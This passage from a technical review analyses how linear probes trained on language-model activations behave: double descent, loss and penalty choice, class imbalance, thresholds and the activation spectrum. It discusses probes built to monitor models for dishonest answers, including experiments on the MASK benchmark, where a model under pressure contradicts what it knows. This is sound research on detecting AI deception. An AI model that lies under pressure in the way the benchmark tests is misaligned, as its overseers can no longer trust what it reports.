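The unpenalised error falls until p = 512, rises to the peak and then falls again, a pattern known as double descent. The mean-difference probe improves steadily. Discarding coordinates at random to avoid overfitting is a bad idea here because it removes signal and can move the probe onto the peak.

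Deng, Kammoun and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *A model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification*, find the same overall pattern for unpenalised logistic regression on equal-noise clusters. In their simulations, with 200 training examples and up to 600 coordinates, the lowest error came after the peak when the signal was spread evenly, as in the table, but could come before it when the first few coordinates held most of the signal. The logistic peak is at the separability threshold, where there are more than twice as many examples as coordinates, rather than where the two numbers are equal.

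With very few labels, the agreement extends to the error. Unpenalised logistic regression then converges in direction to the max-margin classifier, the separating hyperplane farthest from the nearest training examples. Deng and colleagues' equation for its error includes an average over only the examples that the margin constraint affects. At n/d = 1/40 and s = 2, this average leaves out only about one example in a billion. If the average includes every example, the equation can be solved by hand and gives exactly the ridge result, with its factor √(1 − n/d).

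Wang and Thrampoulidis prove that, with enough dimensions, the max-margin classifier is the minimum-norm interpolator, because every training example lies exactly on the margin and the classifier therefore fits the labels exactly. Their proof requires d to exceed 10n ln n + n − 1, which allows up to 89 labels at d = 4,096. It also requires d to exceed an unspecified constant times n√(ln 2n) s. For 64 labels at s = 2, the formula gives both unpenalised classifiers an error of 31.5%, against 31.4% for the mean-difference probe.

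## Hinge and logistic classifiers

The hinge and logistic losses have no formula for w like the ridge solution, so a computer has to search for the minimum. Theory can still predict the error of whatever the search finds, because the result is always a mean-difference probe with unequal weights. Setting the gradient of the objective to zero gives

$$\lambda w=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i\,y_i x_i,\qquad c_i=-\ell'(v_i),$$

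where v_i is the margin of training example i. The mean-difference probe gives every example the same weight c. The three losses make the weight depend on the margin:

- square: c = 1 − v, which turns negative once the margin passes 1
- hinge: c = 1 below a margin of 1, c = 0 above it, and anything in between for an example exactly at 1
- logistic: c = 1/(1 + e^v), the probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong label

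Mai and Liao derive the error of such a classifier for any smooth convex loss. When the classes are balanced and the noise is equal in all directions, their result reduces to the formula for the mean-difference probe with a smaller number of labels:

$$\text{error}=Q\!\left(\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+d/n_{\text{eq}}}}\right),\qquad n_{\text{eq}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i c_i\right)^2}{\sum_i c_i^2}.$$

If half the examples have weight 1 and the rest have weight 0, then n_eq = n/2. n_eq is the same quantity as the "equivalent labels" in the table of ridge errors at n = d. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it never exceeds n, and it equals n only when all the weights are equal. So for these clusters, no choice of loss and penalty can beat the plain mean difference, which agrees with the earlier Bayesian argument.

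The formula doesn't show that the weights depend on the noise. An example whose noise points along w has a larger margin and therefore a smaller weight. Mai and Liao's theorem implies that, with equal noise, this dependence shortens w but doesn't change its direction.

### Three equations for three unknowns

Predicting n_eq before training requires the distribution of the training margins. Set σ = 1 and write

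$$w=A\mu+Bu,$$

where u is a unit vector in a random direction, practically orthogonal to μ. The number A measures the classifier's overlap with the true direction and B its orthogonal noise. The margin r of a new example is then Gaussian, with mean As² and variance A²s² + B².

Training examples have larger margins than new ones, because the optimiser adjusted w to suit them. To find out how much larger, imagine training without one example and then adding it. Its margin moves from r to

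$$v=\text{prox}_\gamma(r)=\arg\min_{u}\left\{\ell(u)+\frac{(u-r)^2}{2\gamma}\right\}.$$

This function is the proximal operator of the loss. It balances the example's own loss against a penalty for moving its margin away from r, and a larger γ reduces the penalty. For the square loss, v = (r + γ)/(1 + γ), a weighted average of r and 1. For the hinge loss, the margin rises by γ but stops at 1, and margins already above 1 don't change. For the logistic loss, v solves v = r + γ/(1 + e^v), which takes a few numerical steps to solve.

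Mignacco and colleagues give a system of equations that determines the classifier. For balanced clusters with unit noise, it simplifies to

$$A=\frac nd\,\mathbb E[v-r],\qquad B^2=\frac nd\,\mathbb E\big[(v-r)^2\big],\qquad \lambda\gamma+\mathbb E\!\left[1-\frac{dv}{dr}\right]=\frac dn .$$

The expectations are over the Gaussian margin r, whose mean and variance depend on A and B, so one has to solve all three equations together.

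The shift v − r equals γ times the example's weight c. Each example contributes c times μ, and these contributions add up, so A depends on the average shift. The noise vectors point in unrelated directions, so only their squared lengths add up, and B² depends on the average squared shift.

The equation for γ involves 1 − dv/dr, which measures how strongly the loss resists changes to an example's margin. With the hinge loss, 1 − dv/dr is 1 for examples with a margin of exactly 1, and 0 for all others. The share of training examples with a margin of exactly 1 is therefore d/n − λγ, so there are at most d of them.

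The square loss allows a check by hand. With n = d, s = 2 and λ = 1, the equation for γ becomes γ + γ/(1 + γ) = 1, so γ = 0.618. The other two equations then give A = 0.151 and B = 0.206. The margin of a new example has mean 0.604 and standard deviation 0.366, so the error is Q(1.65) = 4.9%, which matches Dobriban and Wager's formula.

For the other two losses, Mignacco and colleagues start from a guess and apply the equations repeatedly until the predicted error stops changing. This replaces a search over thousands of weights with a search over three numbers. Their proof uses an inequality of Gordon's to replace the random n × d matrix of activations with two random vectors. Physicists had earlier derived equations of this kind by the replica method, which is not rigorous. Mai and Liao derive their equations by working out what changes when one example or one coordinate is left out. In their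 simulations with only 300 dimensions, averaged over 500 runs, the predicted error of logistic regression is almost exact.

### When a hyperplane can always split the training data

When there are fewer labels (n) than dimensions (d), fitting the labels exactly means solving n linear equations in d unknown weights. If the activations are linearly independent, a solution exists even when the labels are random.

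Splitting the classes requires only the right sign for each score, which is easier than hitting an exact value, so separation remains possible beyond n = d. For coin-toss labels the limit is n = 2d, a result that Mignacco and colleagues credit to a 1965 paper by Cover. Real separation between the clusters raises the limit. For balanced classes, their formula for the separability threshold is equivalent to

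$$\left(\frac nd\right)^{*}=\max_{\theta}\;\frac{\sin^2\theta}{\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\,Z-s\cos\theta)^2\big]},$$

where Z is a standard normal variable. The denominator is the average squared distance by which examples fall on the wrong side of a hyperplane whose normal makes an angle θ with μ.

The threshold is 2 labels per dimension at s = 0, 3.7 at s = 1, about 21 at s = 2 and over 300 at s = 3. With s = 2 and d = 4,096, a hyperplane can perfectly separate the training classes with up to about 85,000 labels, even though the best possible classifier misclassifies 2.3% of new examples. Almost all probing datasets are far smaller. Gao and colleagues report that labelled activations from language models are often nearly separable.

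### Why weak penalties lead to the maximum margin

If w separates the training classes, multiplying it by t changes each margin from v_i to tv_i, and for large t the logistic loss of an example is close to e^(−tv_i). The example with the smallest margin then accounts for nearly all of the total loss, so the best direction for a given length of w is the one that maximises the smallest margin. This is the direction of the maximum-margin classifier. Weakening the penalty lets w grow, so the logistic classifier turns towards this direction as λ goes to zero. Unpenalised gradient descent converges to the same direction.

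The hinge classifier reaches the maximum-margin solution at a nonzero penalty λ. Once λ is small enough for every training example to have a margin of at least 1, reducing it further does not change the classifier.

As the penalty λ shrinks, the logistic classifier converges to the maximum-margin classifier extremely slowly, because its margins grow only with the logarithm of 1/λ. Mignacco and colleagues compared the two losses at s = 1 with about two labels per dimension, where the classes are separable. The logistic error had not reached its limit even at penalties around 10⁻¹⁰. In practice, a logistic probe with a weak penalty is therefore not a maximum-margin classifier, and this lowers its error. The table gives the error the equations predict for d = 4,096 and s = 2.

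| Penalty λ | Square, 1,024 labels | Hinge, 1,024 | Logistic, 1,024 | Square, 4,096 labels | Hinge, 4,096 | Logistic, 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| → 0 | 11.0% | 10.4% | 10.4% | 50% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| 1/n | 11.0% | 10.4% | 9.4% | 37.7% | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| 0.1 | 10.8% | 10.4% | 8.8% | 11.1% | 7.0% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 9.6% | 10.4% | 8.2% | 4.9% | 5.5% | 3.8% |
| 10 | 8.1% | 8.0% | 7.9% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
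| → ∞ | 7.9% | 7.9% | 7.9% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.7% |

With 4,096 labels, logistic regression at scikit-learn's default, λ = 1/n, has 5.8% error, compared with 37.7% for the ridge classifier. But the mean-difference probe needs only about 1,640 labels to match logistic regression's error. The gap is smaller when logistic regression has 1,024 labels, which the mean-difference probe can match with about 780.

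With the hinge and logistic losses, the error does not peak at n = d. With a vanishing penalty, it falls steadily but slowly as labels are added, from 10.4% to 7.0% and then to 6.2% at twice as many labels as dimensions. It is still 4.8% at the separability threshold, which is about 21 labels per dimension. Mignacco and colleagues find a kink in the curve at that point, and a moderate penalty smooths it away.

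With 64 labels, probes trained with any of the three losses have practically the same error as the mean-difference probe at every penalty, provided the threshold is at the midpoint between the classes.

### Why an infinite penalty is best for balanced clusters

A very strong penalty makes w short, and then all the training margins are close to zero. Near zero any smooth loss is almost a straight line, ℓ(v) ≈ ℓ(0) + ℓ′(0)v. Substituting this into the objective and minimising gives

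$$w\approx\frac{-\ell'(0)}{\lambda}\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i .$$

The slope −ℓ′(0) is 1 for the square and hinge losses and ½ for the logistic loss. It affects only the length of w, whose direction is that of the mean-difference probe in all three cases. Examples with nearly equal margins have nearly equal weights c, so n_eq approaches n.

Mignacco and colleagues use this reasoning to extend the infinite-penalty result from ridge to the other losses. For balanced clusters with equal noise, the error at infinite λ matches the attainable Bayes error at every n/d. If the classes are even slightly unbalanced, the best λ is finite and the error stays above the Bayes error.

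The hinge loss is exactly linear below a margin of 1, so a large enough finite penalty λ makes the hinge classifier a mean-difference probe. The penalty must keep every training margin below 1, and the margins average (s² + d/n)/λ. At s = 2 and d = 4,096, this requires a λ of roughly 90 with 64 labels, but only about 13 with 4,096 labels. If the classes are balanced, the hinge objective then does not depend on the bias, so the practitioner has to set the threshold separately.

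The same λ also regularises a logistic probe more strongly than a ridge probe. The curvature of the logistic loss is at most ¼, against 1 for the square loss, so λ is at least four times as large relative to the curvature. This is why the logistic columns in the table approach the optimum at smaller λ. A λ tuned for a ridge probe is therefore unsuitable for a logistic one.

### Is the square loss the best loss?

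With equal noise, the three losses give the same error at infinite λ. More generally, Mai and Liao prove that for balanced Gaussian clusters with any shared covariance and at any n/d, the square loss with its best penalty gives an error at least as low as that of any other smooth convex loss with its own best penalty.

The square loss is also provably best without a penalty when n exceeds d, for a geometric reason. At λ = 0 the gradient condition becomes Σc_i y_i x_i = 0, which imposes d linear constraints on the n weights c_i. The number of equivalent labels is largest when the weights are as close to constant as the constraints allow. These weights are the projection of the vector (1, 1, …, 1) onto the subspace that satisfies the constraints, and the residuals of a least-squares fit are exactly this projection. No linear combination of classifiers trained with different losses can do better.

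The theorem about unpenalised classifiers covers only losses that have a minimum. The unpenalised logistic loss has none below the separability threshold, so at s = 2 the theorem applies to logistic regression only above about 21 labels per dimension. It therefore does not contradict the numbers above for s = 2 and n = 2d, where unpenalised logistic regression has an error of 6.2% and the unpenalised ridge classifier has 9.1%.

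These theorems give practitioners little reason to switch from logistic regression to ridge. The theorems compare the losses, each at its best penalty, but the table shows that too weak a penalty degrades a ridge classifier far more than a logistic one when n is close to d.

### The teacher–student model, where the best penalty is finite

The conclusions change if the activations form a single Gaussian cloud and a hidden direction β determines the labels. In the simplest teacher–student model, the label y is the sign of x·β. The cloud has no gap where the label changes, and many examples lie close to that boundary.

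*Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons* solves the corresponding fixed-point equations for this model. Logistic regression with the best finite penalty comes within about 10⁻⁵ of the attainable Bayes error across the range of n/d examined. The best penalty falls towards zero as the number of labels grows. With many labels per dimension, the maximum-margin classifier has an error of about 0.50 × d/n, close to the Bayes-optimal 0.44 × d/n. Ridge has a much larger error, because its error shrinks only as the square root of d/n.

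The infinite penalty fails in the single-cloud model because the examples are not equally informative. In the cluster model, every labelled activation is an equally noisy copy of μ, so weighting them unequally wastes data. In the single cloud, an example far from the boundary would have the same label under many slightly different directions, while an example near the boundary rules out more of them. A logistic classifier with a moderate penalty suits the single cloud because it gives less weight to the distant examples.

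The best ridge penalty has a remarkably simple form. *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons* reports a value near 0.5708 at every n/d, first found numerically. Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Ridge-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization in High Dimensions*, derive a general formula. With activations scaled to unit variance, and in the objective used here, it is

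$$\lambda_{\text{best}}=\frac{1-\nu^2}{\nu^2}\cdot\frac dn ,$$

where ν is the correlation between the label and the hidden score x·β. For sign labels ν² = 2/π, so the constant is π/2 − 1 = 0.5708. The two papers agree because the constant applies to a summed loss with inputs divided by √d. In terms of the average loss, the best λ falls as 1/n.

Since scikit-learn's λ is 1/(nC), a fixed C scales the penalty correctly with n. But C = 1 gives a penalty of 1/n, while the best ridge penalty for sign labels is about 0.57d/n, or 2,300/n at d = 4,096. Noisier labels need a stronger penalty. If the probability of a positive label is a logistic function of a hidden score with standard deviation 1, the coefficient rises from 0.57 to about 4.9.

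How much the choice of loss matters depends on how noisy the labels are and how many there are. Taheri and colleagues compare the tuned square loss with the best convex loss, measuring error by the squared tangent of the angle between w and β. For logistic labels with a signal strength of 1, the square loss has at most 0.3% more error. At a strength of 10, its error could be up to 2.4 times as large under their bound. For sign labels, the square loss has less than 1% more error at n/d = 0.5 and almost three times as much at n/d = 8. Mai and Liao note that Taheri and coauthors had separately proved the square loss optimal for unpenalised classifiers on equal-noise clusters, so the disagreement about the best loss comes from the data model, not the method of analysis.

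Gao and colleagues restate the equations for penalised logistic regression with logistic labels. Their unknowns are again the alignment with the hidden direction, the orthogonal noise and a proximal parameter. Given the angle θ between w and β, the accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy}=2\,\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{\Phi(Z\cot\theta)}{1+e^{-kZ}}\right],$$

where k is the signal strength and Z is standard normal. They describe the theory's role as "explanatory rather than prescriptive".

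The same analysis links accuracy to the stability of the probe's direction. Gao and colleagues approximate the cosine similarity between two probes trained on separate sets as cos²θ, because the probes share only their components along β. The argument also applies to the cluster model. With 64 labels, s = 2 and d = 4,096, two mean-difference probes trained on separate sets have a cosine similarity of only 0.06, even though each is the best detector obtainable from its data. Low similarity between two few-label probes therefore does not show that either was badly trained.

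### Which model suits which concept

The cluster model suits labels that name a kind of text, such as whether a prompt is in French or English, or whether a question is about chemistry or history. Texts of each kind vary in many other ways, but few are halfway between the two. Data built by writing separate positive and negative examples should also tend to form clusters.

The teacher–student model is more natural when the labels come from cutting a graded property at a threshold. The positive class might be reviews with more than three stars, comments with a toxicity rating above 0.5, or answers to which a model assigns a probability above 0.5. Many examples then lie near the threshold, and their labels could easily have been different. If researchers discard the middle of the scale, they leave a gap between the classes, which moves the data back towards two clusters.

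There is some evidence for clusters in data other than language model activations. Loureiro and colleagues cite earlier work in which a teacher–student Gaussian model predicted the error of ridge regression on real datasets but failed for logistic classification. They also cite a finding that the outputs of generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator, behave like Gaussian mixtures.

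Assuming the wrong data model does little harm when labels are scarce. The table compares the mean-difference probe, which is best for equal-noise clusters, with a ridge probe at λ = 0.57 × d/n, the best ridge penalty for sign labels.

| n/d | Clusters (s = 2), mean difference | Clusters, ridge | Teacher–student, mean difference | Teacher–student, ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/64 | 31.4% | 31.4% | 46.8% | 46.8% |
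| 1/4 | 7.9% | 8.9% | 37.9% | 37.4% |
| 1 | 3.7% | 5.8% | 28.6% | 25.7% |
| 10 | 2.4% | 3.0% | 12.0% | 7.8% |

At 64 labels in 4,096 dimensions, the best penalty is infinite under one model and about 37 under the other, but the errors of the two resulting probes differ by at most a tenth of a percentage point. At n = d, choosing the penalty with the wrong model raises the error by two or three points. With ten labels per dimension, the mean difference and ridge are both poor choices for a graded property, since tuned logistic regression would have an error of only about 4%.

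A practitioner can try to tell the models apart by plotting the probe's scores on held-out examples. Two equal Gaussian clusters produce two humps only if their separation along the probe's direction, s cos θ, exceeds 1. At s = 2 and d = 4,096, this takes about 340 labels. A probe trained on 64 labels has s cos θ of 0.49, so its scores form a single hump even when the activations form two clusters. In that case, the way the labels were made is a better guide to the right model than the plot.

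## Few positive examples and many negative ones

Most of the results so far assume equal numbers of positive and negative examples, but monitoring data is rarely balanced. A company that wants to detect dishonest answers may have ten confirmed cases and thousands of ordinary answers. It can train the probe on all of these examples, or discard most of the negatives to get a balanced set.

Suppose there are n₊ positives and n₋ negatives, and measure distances in noise units, so that σ = 1. Half the difference between the class averages is μ plus a noise vector, whose squared length is about

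$$N=\frac d4\left(\frac1{n_+}+\frac1{n_-}\right).$$

With equal classes, N is d/n, as before. Adding negatives can at most halve N, because even an unlimited number removes only the second term. Doubling both classes of a balanced set also halves N, so ten positives with unlimited negatives give the same N as 20 positives with 20 negatives. With ten negatives per positive, N is already within 10% of its lower limit.

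The separation along the mean-difference probe's direction is now s cos θ = s²/√(s² + N). A random positive outscores a random negative by 2s cos θ on average, with a standard deviation of √2, so

$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\big(\sqrt2\,s\cos\theta\big).$$

The table applies this at d = 3,584, the width of Google's Gemma-2-9b, and assumes a separation of s = 3. Recall is the share of positives detected at a threshold that misclassifies 1% of negatives.

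| Positives | AUC, balanced | AUC, 1,750 negatives | Recall, balanced | Recall, 1,750 negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.618 | 0.664 | 3% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.697 | 0.766 | 6% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.823 | 0.900 | 16% | 30% |
| 50 | 0.971 | 0.992 | 64% | 87% |
| 100 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 87% | 97% |

With 100 positives, the extra negatives raise the AUC by less than 0.01 because it is already close to 1. Recall still rises by ten percentage points, so AUC is a poor guide to the value of extra negatives once a probe is fairly good.

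### Experiments on spam and dishonesty

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, compared the two ways of training. On Gemma-2-9b they trained probes to detect spam in the Enron emails, using activations after layer 20 and either 1,750 negatives or as many negatives as positives. On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct they used layer 50 and MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model under pressure contradicts an answer it gives to neutral questions. The MASK data included 340 negatives. They kept only MASK examples where the model's answers showed that it knew the truth, and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds.

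The linear probes were logistic regressions with C fixed at 1 and no validation set, because someone with only three positives, for example, can hardly spare one for tuning. The study also included attention probes, probes on sparse features, and a probe that compares an activation's cosine similarities to the two class averages. The test sets were balanced. The table shows the average gain from using all the negatives, for the five probes with the highest AUC at 1 to 10 positives.

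| Test data | AUC gain, 1–10 positives | AUC gain, 50–150 | Recall gain, 1–10 | Recall gain, 50–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | +0.045 | 0.000 | +0.093 | +0.015 |
| MASK | +0.055 | +0.007 | +0.034 | +0.041 |
| SMS messages (trained on Enron) | +0.012 | −0.011 | −0.031 | −0.059 |

As predicted, the first two rows show a moderate AUC gain that vanishes as the number of positive examples grows. On MASK, the recall gain remains after the AUC gain has nearly vanished, which the formula also predicts.

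The size of the gain is a weaker test, because s is unknown. Averaged over 1 to 10 positives, the formula predicts a gain of about 0.07 at s = 3, but about 0.045 at both s = 2 and s = 4.5. At s = 2, it also predicts a gain of about 0.05 at 100 positives, where the experiment found none. So if the spam results fit equal-noise clusters at all, s is around 4.5. The experiment's averages also mix several kinds of probe, and the formula describes only one.

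Because C is fixed, going from 20 examples to 1,760 weakens the penalty λ from 1/20 to 1/1,760, so the comparison changes the regularisation along with the data. With almost no penalty, a ridge classifier loses the factor √(1 − n/d), which is 0.71 at 1,760 examples, so its AUC with ten positives would be 0.82 with or without the extra negatives.

Logistic regression is much safer. As its penalty weakens, it approaches the max-margin classifier, which Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025) analyse for unequal Gaussian clusters in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*. Their equations give the max-margin classifier an AUC of 0.895 in this example, compared with 0.900 for the mean-difference probe. A logistic probe at C = 1 should fall between the two, so tuning C could add little to the AUC.

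The SMS results suggest that the source of the negatives matters. More Enron negatives give a better estimate of the direction from ordinary Enron emails to Enron spam, but the best direction for text messages may be different. Tyagi and Heimersheim call these results inconclusive, and the AUC changes are small. The recall losses are larger, and recall at a low false-positive rate is the relevant measure for a monitor that processes a lot of harmless traffic.

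Positive examples are scarce, so Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini write new spam from the 1 to 10 real examples. For the five best probes, doubling the positives this way worked best, adding 0.026 to the AUC and 0.104 to recall. They estimate that this is about as good as doubling the real examples. Across all 13 probes, tripling was best. Performance fell with ten or twenty times the original number of positives, especially when there were very few real examples.

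One would expect this if generated spam differs systematically from real spam. Averaging many generated examples removes their individual noise but not their shared difference from real spam, and at twenty times the original number they make up 95% of the positive average. The cosine-similarity probes, which rely directly on class averages, deteriorated markedly. Some of the generated emails were also near-copies of each other, so averaging them reduces the noise very little.

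In the study, probes on larger Qwen3 models often needed fewer positives, though the trend had exceptions. Larger models have wider activations, which on its own should make probing harder. With few positives, the AUC depends on roughly s⁴n₊/d, so the separation s must grow by half between the 0.6-billion-parameter model (d = 1,024) and the 14-billion one (d = 5,120) to keep the AUC constant. If the clusters roughly fit the theoretical model, spam must be considerably better separated in the larger network.

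### The midpoint is the wrong threshold

AUC and recall at a fixed false-positive rate don't depend on the threshold that training produces. But a deployed probe needs a threshold, and the default can be useless when the classes are unequal in size.

With ten positives and 1,750 negatives in 3,584 dimensions, the obvious threshold, the midpoint between the two class averages, lies much too far towards the positive side. The positive average is about 19 noise units from the true class mean, in a direction that new positives don't share, while the negative average is only 1.4 units off.

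Dobriban and Wager cover this in their Theorem 3.2, which gives the error of regularised discriminant analysis for any class sizes and any constant c added to the score. For the mean-difference probe with equal noise it reduces to

$$\text{missed positives}=Q\!\left(\frac{s^2-h+c}{\sqrt{s^2+N}}\right),\qquad \text{false positives}=Q\!\left(\frac{s^2+h-c}{\sqrt{s^2+N}}\right),$$

$$h=\frac d4\left(\frac1{n_+}-\frac1{n_-}\right).$$

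The midpoint rule is c = 0, and h measures how far off it is. The theorem weights the two error rates by the class frequencies at test time, which may differ from those in the training set.

At s = 3 with ten positives and 1,750 negatives, s² is 9 and h is 89. The midpoint rule then misses practically every new positive, even though the probe's AUC is 0.90. With 100 positives, h is 8.4 and the rule detects 55% of positives with almost no false alarms. Setting c = h raises the detection rate to 98% and flags 1.8% of negatives, without changing the probe's direction or AUC.

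Lyu and colleagues find the same division for the max-margin classifier when they let the class imbalance grow with the dimension. In the notation used here, the trained threshold is adequate if d/n₊ is much smaller than s². If d/n₊ lies well between s² and s⁴, the classifier misses nearly all positives at the trained threshold but can detect nearly all of them once the threshold is moved. If d/n₊ is beyond s⁴, no threshold helps. The formulas above explain both boundaries, because h overtakes s² at the first and the noise in the direction overwhelms the signal at the second.

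In a monitoring project, the simplest remedy is to set the threshold on held-out negatives, for example at the score that 1% of them exceed. This requires neither positives nor an estimate of h. Holding back 500 of the 1,750 negatives would hardly affect the direction, since it raises N from 90.1 to 90.3.

### Why the best penalty becomes finite

The best penalty strength λ is infinite for balanced clusters with equal noise, but Mignacco and colleagues found a finite optimum for clusters of unequal size. *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (Adomaityte, Sicuro and Vivo, 2023) confirmed this with the square loss at two examples per dimension. As the clusters approached a Gaussian shape, the best λ grew without limit for classes of equal size but levelled off when one class held a quarter of the data.

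The ridge classifier's direction keeps improving as the penalty λ grows, even when the classes are unequal. The direction is still the mean difference multiplied by (S + λI)⁻¹, and with Gaussian noise the estimated covariance S is independent of the class averages, whatever the class sizes. The covariance factor K is therefore the same function of λ and n/d as for balanced classes.

The threshold is what deteriorates. Let q be the fraction of positives in the training set, and let u = w·μ. With a learned, unpenalised bias, the average score of a new example with label y is

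$$u\,y+(2q-1)(1-u).$$

A strong penalty shrinks u towards zero, leaving only 2q − 1, which is negative when positives are rare. So a very large λ puts every input in the larger class, as noted earlier for ridge classifiers.

The next table separates the two effects for a ridge classifier with 100 positives, 1,750 negatives, d = 3,584 and s = 3. The overall error is for test data with the same share of positives as the training data, 5.4%.

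| Penalty λ | AUC | Positives detected, learned threshold | Overall error, learned threshold | Overall error, best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| → 0 | 0.980 | 54% | 2.7% | 2.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.987 | 48% | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 0.996 | 12% | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0% | 5.4% | 0.7% |
| → ∞ | 0.998 | 0% | 5.4% | 0.7% |

Choosing λ by accuracy would lead to almost no penalty, while choosing it by AUC would lead to the strongest one available. AUC depends only on the direction, but accuracy also depends on the learned threshold, so tuning λ for accuracy makes the direction somewhat worse in order to improve a threshold that could be set separately. Here, the lowest error with a learned threshold is about four times the lowest error with a well-chosen one.

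Baldassi, Malatesta and colleagues (2020), in *Wide flat minima and optimal generalization in classifying high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures*, similarly separated the bias from the penalty. They studied the square loss at s = 1 and n/d = 0.7 with 20% positives, where the Bayes-optimal error is 16.8%. The classifier can reach this error if λ is chosen well and the bias is set by hand, but not if the bias is learned in training, whatever the value of λ.

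Part of that gap comes from an assumption behind the Bayes-optimal figure, not from λ or the threshold. The figure assumes that the true midpoint between the clusters is known to be the origin, so every negative is a noisy copy of −μ and negatives alone can reveal the direction. The fit can use this information when the bias is set by hand, but not when the bias is learned. In Baldassi and colleagues' example, the mean-difference probe with the best threshold has an error of 18.0%, and the ridge classifier with a learned bias reaches about 18.5% at its best λ, near 1.1. More than two-thirds of the gap therefore comes from not knowing the midpoint, and the rest from the compromise between threshold and direction.

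Nobody knows the midpoint for a real concept in a language model. The published Bayes-optimal curves assume it is known, so they are too optimistic a benchmark when the classes are unequal in size. For example, with ten positives, 1,750 negatives and s = 3, knowing the midpoint would reduce N from 90 to 2 and raise the AUC from 0.90 to above 0.999.

Class imbalance also affects code that computes a probe as the average of y times x, where y is the ±1 label and x is the activation. Mignacco and colleagues show that this average, with a tuned bias, is Bayes-optimal in their model even for unequal clusters. But on raw activations with rare positives, it is roughly the negative class average with its sign flipped. Subtracting the overall mean activation first, or averaging each class separately and taking the difference, gives the mean-difference direction.

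### What class weights can change

A common response to unequal class sizes is to weight the loss. Scikit-learn's class_weight='balanced' multiplies the loss by n/(2n₊) for each positive example and n/(2n₋) for each negative one, so that both classes have the same total weight. Tyagi and Heimersheim used this setting for their linear probes.

Class weights have a limited effect on the probe's direction. When the bias is unpenalised, its gradient is zero at the optimum, so the positives and negatives have equal total influence on w, with or without class weights. The direction is therefore always a difference between two weighted class averages. Under a very strong penalty, all examples in a class have equal influence, so the direction is the ordinary mean difference in both cases.

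Without class weights, a strongly penalised probe classifies everything as negative. Balanced weights move its threshold to the midpoint between the class averages, but that may not be far enough. In the example with ten positives, the probe still misses practically every new positive.

Class weights also have no effect on the direction at the other extreme, when the penalty vanishes and the training classes are separable. Multiplying an example's logistic loss by 175 raises the margin needed for a given loss by only about log 175 ≈ 5. This shift becomes negligible as the probe's weights, and therefore the margins, grow without limit. The classifier still converges to the maximum-margin solution, with the same threshold as without class weights. Lyu and colleagues note that reweighting and resampling are typically ineffective on separable data.

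Requiring a larger margin for the rare class does work. Lyu and colleagues prove that changing the ratio of the two margins shifts only the bias and leaves the max-margin direction unchanged. In simulations with 100 examples in 200 dimensions, the unadjusted classifier's error on the rare class approached 100% as that class shrank, while the best ratio made the error rates of the two classes equal. Since the direction doesn't change, moving the threshold after training has the same effect.

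They also compared training and test scores on real data. One dataset consisted of film reviews, each represented by 768 activations from the language model BERT, with 2% of the 6,377 training reviews in the rare class. As the theory predicts, the training scores looked like the test scores, except that every score short of the margin had moved up to it. This affects many of the rare class's training scores, so they can't be used to predict how new positives will score or to decide where the threshold should go.

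The choice of solver can matter too. Tyagi and Heimersheim used scikit-learn's liblinear solver, which penalises the bias along with the weights. The two classes' contributions to w then no longer have to balance. If the activations lie far from the origin, this imbalance can add a component along their overall mean to the probe direction, which can lower even the AUC. Centring the activations before training reduces this risk, as does using a solver that leaves the bias unpenalised, such as scikit-learn's default, lbfgs.

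## Correlated activations and the limits of strong shrinkage

The formulas so far mostly assume that activations vary equally in every direction around their class mean. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and this can make a small penalty λ better than a large one. In the main example below, which has 1,024 labels in 4,096 dimensions, an infinite penalty, which is best when the noise is equal in every direction, gives 35% error, while almost no penalty gives 3%.

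### The spectrum of language-model activations

Activations in d dimensions have d perpendicular principal components, and their coordinates along these components are uncorrelated. The variances along the components, sorted from largest to smallest, form the spectrum. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the spectrum at the middle layer of ten models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-70B, pooling all the tokens in a sample of Wikipedia text. The first component accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance.

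This dominance comes from massive activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes them as a handful of coordinates at a single token position whose values are hundreds or thousands of times the typical size and nearly the same for every input. In Llama-3.1-8B that position is the first token. When Delisle and Tan left it out, the first component's share of the variance fell from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%. The share also depends on the layer. In Pythia-1.4B the first component held 93–94% of the variance at layers 3 and 12, but only 11% at the last layer.

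A probe that uses only the last token of a Llama prompt therefore avoids most of this variance, but one that averages over all tokens does not. The average includes the huge first-token vector divided by the number of tokens, so it varies with the length of the text along a direction probably unrelated to the concept. Leaving the first token out of the average should fix this in Llama, but not in Qwen.

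The rest of the spectrum is also very uneven. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) scaled every activation to length 1, which limits the effect of the massive ones, and found that 30 components out of roughly 5,000 still held 40–90% of the variance in six models, with the remainder spread over a long tail. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) models the spectrum inside feed-forward layers, which write into the residual stream, as a power law, with the k-th largest variance proportional to k^(−α). The top tenth of the components hold over 90% of the variance when α is 1.5 or more, but it takes more than half of them to hold that much when α is near 0.8.

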